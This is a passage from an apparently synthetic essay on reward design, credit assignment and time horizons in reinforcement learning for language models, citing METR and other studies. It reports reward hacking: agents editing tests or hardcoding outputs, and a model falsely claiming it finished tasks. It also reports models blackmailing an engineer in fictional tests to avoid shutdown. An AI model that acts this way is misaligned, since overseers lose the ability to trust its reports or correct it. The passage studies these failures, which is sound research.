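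Suppose a social network then uses the function to show short previews of posts. Its developers want each preview to end at the right character. They also want links to keep working, right-to-left languages to display properly, screen readers to read the previews correctly, long posts to load quickly, older pages to stay unchanged, and the next developer to understand the code. The 26 tests still cover the first of these seven requirements as well as before, but they don't cover the other six.

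Requirements can also interact. If the feature has ten on/off settings, there are 1,024 combinations. A developer who tests the default settings and then switches on each setting by itself has covered 11 of them, or about 1%.

Suppose the tests miss $m$ requirements, and the policy meets each of these with probability $q$, independently of the others. If the tests catch every fault in the part they do cover, the chance that a passing solution is good in every respect is

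$$P(\text{all requirements met} \mid \text{tests passed}) = q^m$$

With $q$ fixed at 0.9, this is 81% when the tests miss two requirements and 12% when they miss twenty.

Reinforcement learning on these tests gives a well-built solution the same reward as one that merely passes. Untested qualities improve only if they happen to improve along with the tested ones, and they can get worse if neglecting them makes passing easier. For example, when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, the programs became harder for people to read.

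### Correct answers with wrong steps

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that widely used mathematics benchmarks, even the difficult ones, score models only on their final answers. Some newer datasets include proof problems but provide no way to grade the proofs.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how often a correct answer hides a mistake. For *ProcessBench*, they had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics look for the first wrong step in each of 3,400 step-by-step solutions. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets with olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions from each set reached the right answer. Three experts checked each solution independently, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues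 kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30%.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions marked | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of correct-answer solutions with a wrong step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three experts agreed, sound solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
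| Score of the best existing step-scoring model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Score of a step-scoring model trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Score of o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

If a developer had rewarded these models for correct final answers on Omni-MATH, about half of the rewarded solutions would have contained a step that was false or lacked a necessary justification.

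Solution length explains little of the increase, even though longer solutions offer more chances for a mistake. Solutions had about five steps in GSM8K and eight in Omni-MATH. If the risk per step had stayed the same, the share with a wrong step would have risen from 3.5% to only about 5%.

A better explanation is that sound solutions become rare on hard problems, while lucky ones do not. A model can reach the right answer by assuming that a pattern in the first few cases continues, for instance. If $s$ is the chance that a solution is sound, and $g$ is the chance that a faulty one still reaches the right answer, then

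$$\text{share of correct answers with faulty reasoning} = \frac{g(1-s)}{s+g(1-s)}$$

With $g$ at 10%, this share is 2% when 80% of solutions are sound and 47% when 10% are. The formula also implies that a larger share of weaker models' correct answers should rest on faulty reasoning, but Zheng and colleagues found no model with a notably higher rate than the others. They had left the less accurate models out of the two hardest sets, which may have hidden a difference. Some other feature of hard problems probably matters too, such as how much justification they require.

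People also check steps less reliably on harder problems. The experts hesitated so much over the competition problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, and even then the first three experts agreed on fewer than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Because faulty solutions caused more disagreement, the discarded 30% probably included a disproportionate number of them, so the true share of correct answers with a wrong step may be higher than the table shows.

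The scores in the last three rows are the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones. A model that recognised 90% of sound solutions but located the first error in only 12% of faulty ones would score about 21, the level of the best existing step-scoring model on Omni-MATH. Several of the existing models were trained on sampled labels, which can be wrong when a solution reaches the right answer by luck. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, lost only about 11 points between the easiest set and the hardest, so checking the steps was not beyond every model.

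The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, and the best models are now far better at mathematics. On the olympiad problems that Pandit and colleagues used a year later, frontier models still got 42% of steps wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were free of errors. We can't compare these figures directly with the 51.8%, because the later figures include failed solutions and the marking was stricter.

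Formal proof checkers such as Lean solve this problem by verifying every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and most work outside mathematics has no equivalent checker.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Software projects usually have a human check after the automatic one. A maintainer, who looks after the project's code, reads a proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. METR compared the two checks on 18 requests from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each request had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average.

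The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the request and a working copy of the project, but not the tests. It passed all the developers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions in detail and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed.

| Problem found in review | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
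|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but it revealed little about the rest. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 more minutes to finish each submission that passed, about a third of the time the whole job had originally taken. The estimate is rough and comes from a very small sample, and the reviewers were METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have strict standards that many others lack.

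Some of these problems would be easy to include in an automatic reward, because a program can detect formatting errors and measure how much of the code the agent's own tests run. It is much harder to write a program that judges whether documentation is helpful. A stricter reward can also be harder to learn from. If METR had rewarded only submissions without any of the five problems, all 15 would have scored zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from them. Partial credit would restore the signal but let the policy make up for a serious fault with several easy points.

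A larger follow-up study, METR (2026), recruited actual maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade patches (proposed code changes) for 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

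Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

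The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. If the true figure were 55%, near the bottom of the plausible range, the gap would still be about 16 points. Almost all of the tests' mistakes were in accepting bad patches. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

Maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue, even though the tests were meant to check that. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after feedback. Better instructions might fix many of these problems. But the maintainers also agreed to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' patches look better than they would in practice.

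The follow-up tasks were much smaller, with human patches that changed an average of 17 lines of code, compared with more than 500 in the first study. A larger change has more untested requirements to get wrong, so it makes sense that none of the larger submissions was ready to merge while about half of the smaller ones that passed would have been. But the studies also used different models and reviewers, and only four of the larger submissions had passed their tests.

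METR suggests that the gap helps explain its early 2025 finding that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

### When no honest solution can pass

In the cases so far, the agents left work incomplete in ways that the tests did not cover. An agent can also pass a test by cheating, for example by editing the test or by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs. In several runs of METR's first study, the agent found the original developers' solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

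When a policy is trained on test results, harder tasks increase the reward for cheating relative to honest attempts. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability $p$ and an attempt to cheat passes undetected with probability $c$. Cheating earns more reward on average whenever $c > p$. As a task gets harder, $p$ falls, but $c$ may stay the same because editing the tests can be as easy for a hard task as for a simple one.

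GRPO's update makes this worse because it reinforces cheating most strongly on problems where the policy has no honest successes to learn from. An attempt that passes by cheating gets an advantage of 0.58 if six of eight attempts pass, but 2.65 if it is the only one to pass.

Developers can measure this tendency with coding tasks that have no legitimate solution. Any pass on such a task must involve cheating, so nobody has to read the code to find out whether it passed honestly, as they would on an ordinary task. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own reports on two models released in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task.

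These results show that extensive training had not taught either model to reliably stop and report that a task was impossible. They do not show which model is more honest, because one figure counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports. A model could do either without the other, for example by editing a test and openly admitting it. The figures also do not measure how often the models cheat in normal use, where most tasks have an honest solution. Both companies have since released newer models.

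Bowkis and colleagues think many such errors are relatively easy to catch now, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. A reviewer can see that an agent has edited a test file, but it is much harder to see that an agent chose an experiment because it was likely to give a favourable result.

### Does training on checkable work improve other work?

Developers could accept incomplete checks if the skills that models learn from them carried over to everything else. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that they will. This is plausible because planning, noticing mistakes and keeping track of details help with writing a legal memo as well as a program. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

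These positions are more compatible than they seem. Suppose that a year of training raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 35% on open-ended ones. Performance on open-ended tasks has improved, perhaps because of transfer, but the gap between the two kinds of task has grown from 20 points to 45. To settle the dispute, we would need to know how much of the 15-point gain on open-ended tasks came from training on checkable ones, and none of the main measures was designed to isolate that effect.

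The most striking evidence of improvement comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects. People judge whether a client would find an agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such a large rise makes it hard to argue that progress is limited to tasks with automatic checks.

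But the cause of the rise is unclear. Companies may have trained their models on similar projects with human or model judges, given them better tools, or made them larger. The projects are also fairly easy to judge, because a person can compare the finished product with a professional's. Success on them is therefore weak evidence about tasks where judges are systematically wrong.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the largely software-based tasks that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. On new tasks with checkable answers, that length has reached up to 27 hours of skilled human work. The paper also reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though models still had trouble with two of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot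 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them clearly useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are evidence of both improvement and a remaining gap, but two tasks are too few to estimate the size of that gap across open-ended work.

Kapoor and colleagues rely partly on their own experiment, in which frontier agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The experiment tests a whole research project, including the choice of what to investigate, which no set of unit tests covers. The rejections show that agents fell short at one point in time, but showing that the gap is growing would require the repeated evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues plan to run.

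Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Its data come largely from programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning, so it warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

Records of everyday use avoid this bias toward convenient tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark's task lengths as a description of office work. The exact ratios are less reliable, since Naam converted scores from one index into task lengths on another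 scale, and employees may define tasks and success differently from METR.

METR's study of maintainers offers a closer comparison because it applied both automatic tests and maintainer review to the same patches. From mid-2024 to late 2025, newer models did better on both. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests did not measure. Adjusted acceptance by maintainers rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test scores. The study gives clear evidence that tests overstate the quality of the work, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing. It also cannot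 show whether code quality improved through transfer or because Anthropic trained for it directly.

A better experiment would further train one of two copies of a model on checkable tasks, then have experts compare both copies on open-ended work without knowing which was which. The planning study on Qwen models came closest to this design, and its gains mostly vanished when the same procedures appeared in a different representation. Frontier models train on a far wider range of tasks, so their skills may transfer better.

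Such an experiment would also need to control for length. Freelance projects and research papers take much longer than most benchmark problems, and an agent might fail at them because it loses track of the work, even if every part is easy to check. Length may not be the whole explanation, since models can complete many checkable tasks among METR's newer ones that would take a skilled person more than a day. But a research project can last for months, which makes credit assignment much harder.

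## Long tasks and the problem of assigning credit

Credit assignment means working out which actions caused a final result. It gets harder as the number of actions grows, even when the result is graded perfectly.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives typical lengths for different tasks. A solution to a grade-school word problem takes about 500 tokens, while an answer to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000. An agent's run usually has 10 to 100 turns or more, each with a call to the model and a response from a tool or website, and often exceeds 100,000 tokens in total. In one set-up for SWE-bench, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A policy could use that many tokens to write about 260 solutions to grade-school problems, and it would receive 260 rewards instead of the single reward for the agent's run.

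### One score for every token

Reinforcement learning for language models usually follows the policy gradient, the direction in which to change a network's weights to raise its average reward $J$. If the policy $\pi$ takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ scales this change, and a negative advantage reverses it, making the action less likely. Ideally, the advantage would measure how much the action improved the expected final reward. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing its task before it opens a certain file and a 60% chance afterwards, opening the file should have an advantage of 0.1.

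Nobody knows these chances, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict them. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a critic as large as the policy needs a lot of memory, and that its estimates are poor when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. GRPO has no critic and gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If an agent fails because it deleted a necessary file in its third turn, the sixty sensible turns that followed get the same penalty as the deletion.

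Such an update can still be right on average, because good actions occur more often in successful attempts than bad ones do. On long tasks, however, it can take a very large number of attempts before the updates reinforce good actions more than bad ones.

### How the signal fades with length

Suppose a policy gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success on a task with $N$ steps is then $0.95^N$. With eight attempts per group and a success rate of $p$, the share of groups that contain both successes and failures is

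$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

All other groups have identical rewards, so they give GRPO no learning signal. For the last column of the table, the agent continues after a mistake and remains 95% accurate.

| Steps in the task | Attempts that succeed | Groups with successes and failures | Correct steps in an average failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 9 |
| 30 | 21% | 86% | 28 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47% | 47 |
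| 100 | 0.6% | 4.6% | 95 |

The policy has the same per-step accuracy in all four rows, but at 100 steps more than 95% of its groups contain no success and so provide no training signal. In the remaining groups, training on a failed attempt lowers the probability of about 95 correct steps along with about five wrong ones.

We can also treat the outcome reward as a judge of single steps and calculate its $J = 1-a-b$, which measures the signal strength of a judge with error rates $a$ and $b$. A wrong step always leads to failure, so the reward never approves one. But it approves a correct step only if all the other steps are correct too, which happens 63% of the time with 10 steps and 0.6% of the time with 100. Its $J$ therefore falls from 0.63 to 0.006, even though it grades every final result perfectly.

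A more reliable policy would get a usable signal from the same 100-step task, but training would still penalize many correct steps. With 99.3% accuracy per step, half of the attempts succeed and almost every group is informative. A failed attempt contains 1.4 mistakes on average, and the other 98.6 steps get the same penalty.

The assumption that one mistake ruins an attempt is too pessimistic for most real work. Programmers and agents can both notice a failing test and fix the bug that caused it. If the policy repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, so the success rate at 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 37%, and the share of informative groups rises from 4.6% to 97%. But errors can also be related in ways that lower the success rate, as when an early misunderstanding causes many later mistakes.

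The calculation also treats all tasks of a given length as equally difficult, which makes the signal look stronger than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent that repeatedly attempted tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had a 50% chance of success, six attempts per task would have given mixed results on 97% of the tasks. For the same average success rate, differences in task difficulty always reduce the share of informative groups.

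### When a log cannot reveal whether an action helped

Zhang proves that studying the logs of many attempts can fail to identify the decisive steps, even with unlimited data. Suppose a server is in some unrecorded state in half of an agent's runs, the agent restarts it in exactly those runs, and every run succeeds. The table shows two explanations that would produce the same logs.

| Unrecorded state | Agent's action | Actual result | Result of the opposite action, if restarting helps | Result of the opposite action, if restarting harms |
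|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Restarts | Success | Failure | Success |
| Absent | Does not restart | Success | Success | Failure |

If the first explanation is true, an agent that always restarted the server would succeed every time, and one that never did would succeed half the time. If the second is true, these success rates would be reversed. No analysis of the recorded text, actions and rewards can distinguish the two explanations.

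The example works only if the agent's action perfectly matches the unrecorded state. If the agent sometimes restarted the server at random, some of those runs would fail and reveal which explanation was right. Language models choose actions partly at random, so the proof matters most when something missing from the log, such as an image or an earlier message, has influenced the agent.

Zhang also says a developer can measure an action's effect if they restore the exact situation before it, run both the original action and an alternative, continue both in the same way, and compare the average results. Feeding the old text back into the model is not enough, because that does not restore the files, web pages or other surroundings the agent changed. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, cannot be undone.

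Even where restoring is possible, it takes a lot of compute. Suppose a developer runs eight continuations from every step of a 100-step attempt. The average continuation has about 50 steps left, so the test takes about 400 times as many steps as the attempt itself. For a 10-step attempt, it takes about 40 times as many. Most practical methods therefore try to extract more information from attempts developers have already run.

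### Comparing attempts that reached the same point

Independent attempts at a task sometimes pass through the same situation. GiGPO, a method by Feng and colleagues, groups steps with identical observations and compares what followed them. Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug on a desk, and four of its eight attempts reach the same sink with the same dirty mug. The agent washes the mug and later succeeds in two of these attempts, and walks away and fails in the other two. The four results are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so washing the mug gets a step advantage of +1 and walking away gets -1. GiGPO also discounts later rewards slightly, then adds the step advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

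This comparison uses only final results, so it does not need a judge to decide whether washing a mug is a good idea. But it only works if attempts return to the same situations. A simulated kitchen has few enough states for this to happen often, but two agents writing a large program will rarely produce exactly the same files. Agents with different histories can also have identical observations, as when one agent at the sink has already cleaned another mug and the other has not.

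*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, a method that gives the step comparison more weight when the policy assigned a lower probability to the words in its response. The reasoning is that an uncertain policy is more likely to be at a point where different actions lead to different results.

### Credit in hindsight

Tan and colleagues ask how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. If $h$ is the probability of an action among attempts that go on to succeed, and $\pi$ is its probability among all attempts, the hindsight ratio is

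$$\rho = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

The second equality is Bayes' theorem. If an agent opens a drawer in 20% of all attempts but in 40% of successful ones, $\rho$ is 2, so opening the drawer doubles the chance of success.

The policy has too many possible actions to count, so Tan and colleagues use the policy itself as a critic. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and calculates the probability the policy now assigns to each action it took. It divides each probability by the average for the attempt, limits extreme values, and adds the resulting credit to GRPO's advantage.

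This brings back part of the judge problem. The environment still determines whether the attempt succeeded, but the policy's estimates determine which steps count as important. If the policy wrongly associates a habit with success, that habit will get extra credit. The approximation can add another error because it compares an action with other actions in the attempt instead of with its own earlier probability. A routine action that the policy would have taken anyway can therefore look important.

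In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) avoid using the policy as a critic. They assume that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so the ratio becomes the chance of success from the next state divided by the chance from the current one. To estimate these chances, they merge identical states from all the attempts into one graph and work backwards from the final results. Suppose six attempts go from the hallway to the kitchen and two go to the bedroom. If the kitchen leads to success half the time and the bedroom never does, the estimated chance of success from the hallway is 37.5%. Going to the kitchen raises it to 50%, so the ratio for that action is 1.33. The method also applies a discount that favors shorter routes.

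A failed attempt can earn some credit this way, such as for reaching the kitchen before the agent made its mistake. GraphHCA beat GRPO by up to 24.6 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and beat the best earlier step-level method by up to 4.7 points. Like GiGPO, it needs different attempts to pass through some of the same states. Its estimate is also less reliable when a website or a person responds unpredictably to the same action.

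The next table gives published success rates for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld and on WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

| Method | Basis for a step's credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final result of the attempt | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | Also compares attempts from the same observation | 90.8% | 75.2% |
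| HCAPO | Also uses the policy's probabilities in hindsight | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GACA | GiGPO's comparison with adjustable weights | 98.2% | 83.6% |

Differences in training explain part of these gains. The GACA paper took its GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier work and reported its own model at its best point in training. It also includes a fairer comparison, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. Earlier work had reported 72.8% for GRPO at that size, but a model trained in the GACA paper's own set-up with only whole-attempt credit reached 85.9%. Step credit alone reached 84.6%, the best fixed mixture 93.1% and the adjustable mixture 96.9%. So more than half of the apparent 24-point gain over GRPO came from something other than better credit assignment.

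The remaining 11 points are a substantial improvement, and a further test suggests that they depend on crediting the right steps. Randomly reassigning the weights among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5%. Each result comes from a single trained model, so chance variation between training runs could account for some of these differences.

These tasks are also short compared with most agent work. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps and WebShop allowed 15 in these experiments. None of the comparisons varied only the length of the task, so they do not show whether step-level credit becomes more valuable as tasks get longer.

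None of these methods works when every attempt in a group fails, because every state then leads to failure and no step looks better than any other. HCAPO also has no successful outcome to look back from. In the 100-step example, step-level credit would get more signal from the 4.6% of groups that contain a success, but none from the rest.

### Learned scores for steps

A process reward scores each step, so it can provide a signal even when every attempt fails. If an agent finds the right file and understands the bug but writes a faulty fix, the first two steps can still be rewarded. This is the most direct answer to sparse rewards, but it also brings back the judge problem most fully, because a person or model has to decide whether each step was good without seeing it lead to success.

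Most evidence that such scores help comes from mathematics, and the gains in reinforcement learning are modest. Gan and colleagues, for example, reported a 2.1% gain over an older step-scoring model. Sun and colleagues' best runs also used process rewards, but they included more problems than the runs with only final answers, and the extra problems may explain the improvement. Agent work is harder to score, especially when the records are long.

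Zhang describes scores from critics, step-scoring models and judges as proxies unless a developer has checked them against what happens when the agent continues from the scored step. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined in full, 32 were designed partly to deal with intermediate steps that are hard to verify.

A wrong step score can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose a model gives 0.1 for every search that looks relevant, and a correct answer earns 1. An agent that makes twenty plausible searches and never answers the question earns 2, while one that answers it after three searches earns 1.3. A developer can limit this problem by giving the final result more weight, but then the policy again learns little from groups where every attempt fails.

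Step scores can also distort evaluation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,547 papers on long tasks and warns that developers may train and test agents with signals that define progress in the same way. For example, if both signals count a long list of sources as progress, an agent that collects useless sources will appear to improve in both training and testing.

### Credit that the policy assigns to itself

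*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual steps using summaries that the agent has to write anyway. A long search produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. Each summary must cite the earlier turns that contained important evidence, and the method uses these citations as a first guess about which turns deserve credit.

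A policy rewarded for its own citations could exploit the reward by citing every turn. Yin and colleagues therefore match turns with similar actions, then check the citations against the results of other attempts at the same question.

- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, its positive advantage gets the largest boost.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, its negative advantage can become stronger.
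- If both kinds of attempt cite it, the method removes the boost, because the turn's effect is unclear.

Other cited turns in successful attempts get a smaller boost, and turns the agent did not cite keep GRPO's ordinary advantage. To answer one question, the agent must find out when Catherine, of Franco Silva's birthplace, died. If successful attempts cite a search for Silva's birthplace and failed ones cite a search for his obituary, the method reinforces searching for the birthplace and discourages searching for the obituary.

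With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method scored 8.5 points higher than the best competing method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches. The lead was 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set has only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions. Gains of 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks make it less likely that the improvement was due to chance. Comparing attempts was important in models of different sizes, especially for turns that repeatedly appeared in failures.

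The policy acts as a judge here too, but final results limit the effect of its mistakes because a citation cannot turn a failed attempt's penalty into a reward. The main risk is that a turn may appear only in successful attempts by coincidence, which is quite likely when two citations are enough for the largest boost. Yin and colleagues also assume that each turn contributes independently to the result, which is not true when two searches are useful only in combination.

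### Why agents' time horizons have kept growing

The time horizons of agents trained on final results have grown quickly, even though the arithmetic of long tasks seems to imply that their progress should be slow beyond a certain length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on the same tasks and fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from those times. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

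The trend holds up well to reanalysis, though individual horizons are uncertain. Human completion times are estimates, and some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took this into account and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, but the available data could not settle this.

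Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete by the same factor does not always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. This could exaggerate the speed of earlier progress, but it cannot explain the growth in time horizons from two hours to 27.

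A time horizon in hours also does not translate directly into a number of steps. METR reports that agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person 27 hours may therefore require far fewer decisions from an agent.

The simple model of independent steps helps to explain the remaining growth. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of steps with a mistake that the agent never repairs, the number of steps at which half of all attempts succeed is approximately

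$$N_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

The horizon is about 14 steps when $\varepsilon$ is 5% and about 140 when it is 0.5%. An agent's horizon therefore doubles whenever its rate of unrepaired mistakes halves, and the agent can learn to make fewer mistakes by training on tasks short enough to give a strong signal. In its 2025 paper, METR attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which would lower $\varepsilon$, along with better reasoning and tool use.

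A curriculum would use this by starting with short tasks and moving to longer ones. In the earlier example, training on 100-step tasks at 95% accuracy wastes most groups. If the policy first trains on 10-step tasks until it gets 99% of steps right, it will solve 37% of the 100-step tasks, and 97% of groups will be informative. GRPO partly creates such a curriculum by itself, because tasks that are too long contribute nothing until training on shorter tasks has made the policy more reliable.

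This only works if reliability on short tasks carries over to longer ones. In the experiments on easy-to-hard training, transfer declined as the gap in difficulty grew, so developers would probably need to lengthen tasks gradually. Long tasks also require skills that short ones barely exercise, such as remembering an early decision many turns later. The arithmetic makes curricula a plausible explanation for the growth in horizons, but it does not show how much they contributed at the leading companies.

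More computing power also helps, but it cannot compensate for task length by itself. A policy with 95% accuracy per step needs about 117 attempts at a 100-step task for an even chance of at least one success, and about 20,000 attempts at a 200-step task. Extra attempts are most useful when the policy already succeeds occasionally.

Results from large increases in reinforcement learning are consistent with this. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* later put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.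 METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, from November 2026, also works out at about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown was not yet visible.

Better base models are another explanation, because a policy that makes fewer mistakes gets useful rewards on longer tasks from the start of training. In Wang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, for example, outcome rewards had nothing to reinforce until the language model had learned by imitation to solve some puzzles.

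Some of the growth may not come from training. Chen and colleagues say that the main limit on how long a task an agent can complete is often the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and retries failed actions. For instance, a harness that runs the tests after every change helps an agent catch mistakes, which lowers $\varepsilon$ without changing the model.

METR's trend measures what finished agents can do, not how companies trained them, so it cannot distinguish between these causes. It is strong evidence that credit assignment has not stopped progress on long tasks with checkable results, but weaker evidence that outcome rewards alone are enough, since the companies may also have used demonstrations, step scores or human preferences.

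## Preference training on short chats and behaviour in long agent tasks

A model that can finish a long task may still do it in a way its developers or users would forbid. Developers want models to be honest, refuse harmful requests and respect instructions, such as a ban on publishing certain results. They have mostly taught this behaviour through preference training on short conversations, where a rater can read the whole exchange and compare two replies. An agent needs to behave the same way while it calls tools, often for many turns without anyone monitoring it.

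In fictional tests where they acted as agents, models from Anthropic's 2025 Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Most of the data meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough when people mainly talked to the models. The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs, when it faced unfamiliar agent scenarios. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude.

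### Two rules that fit the same chats

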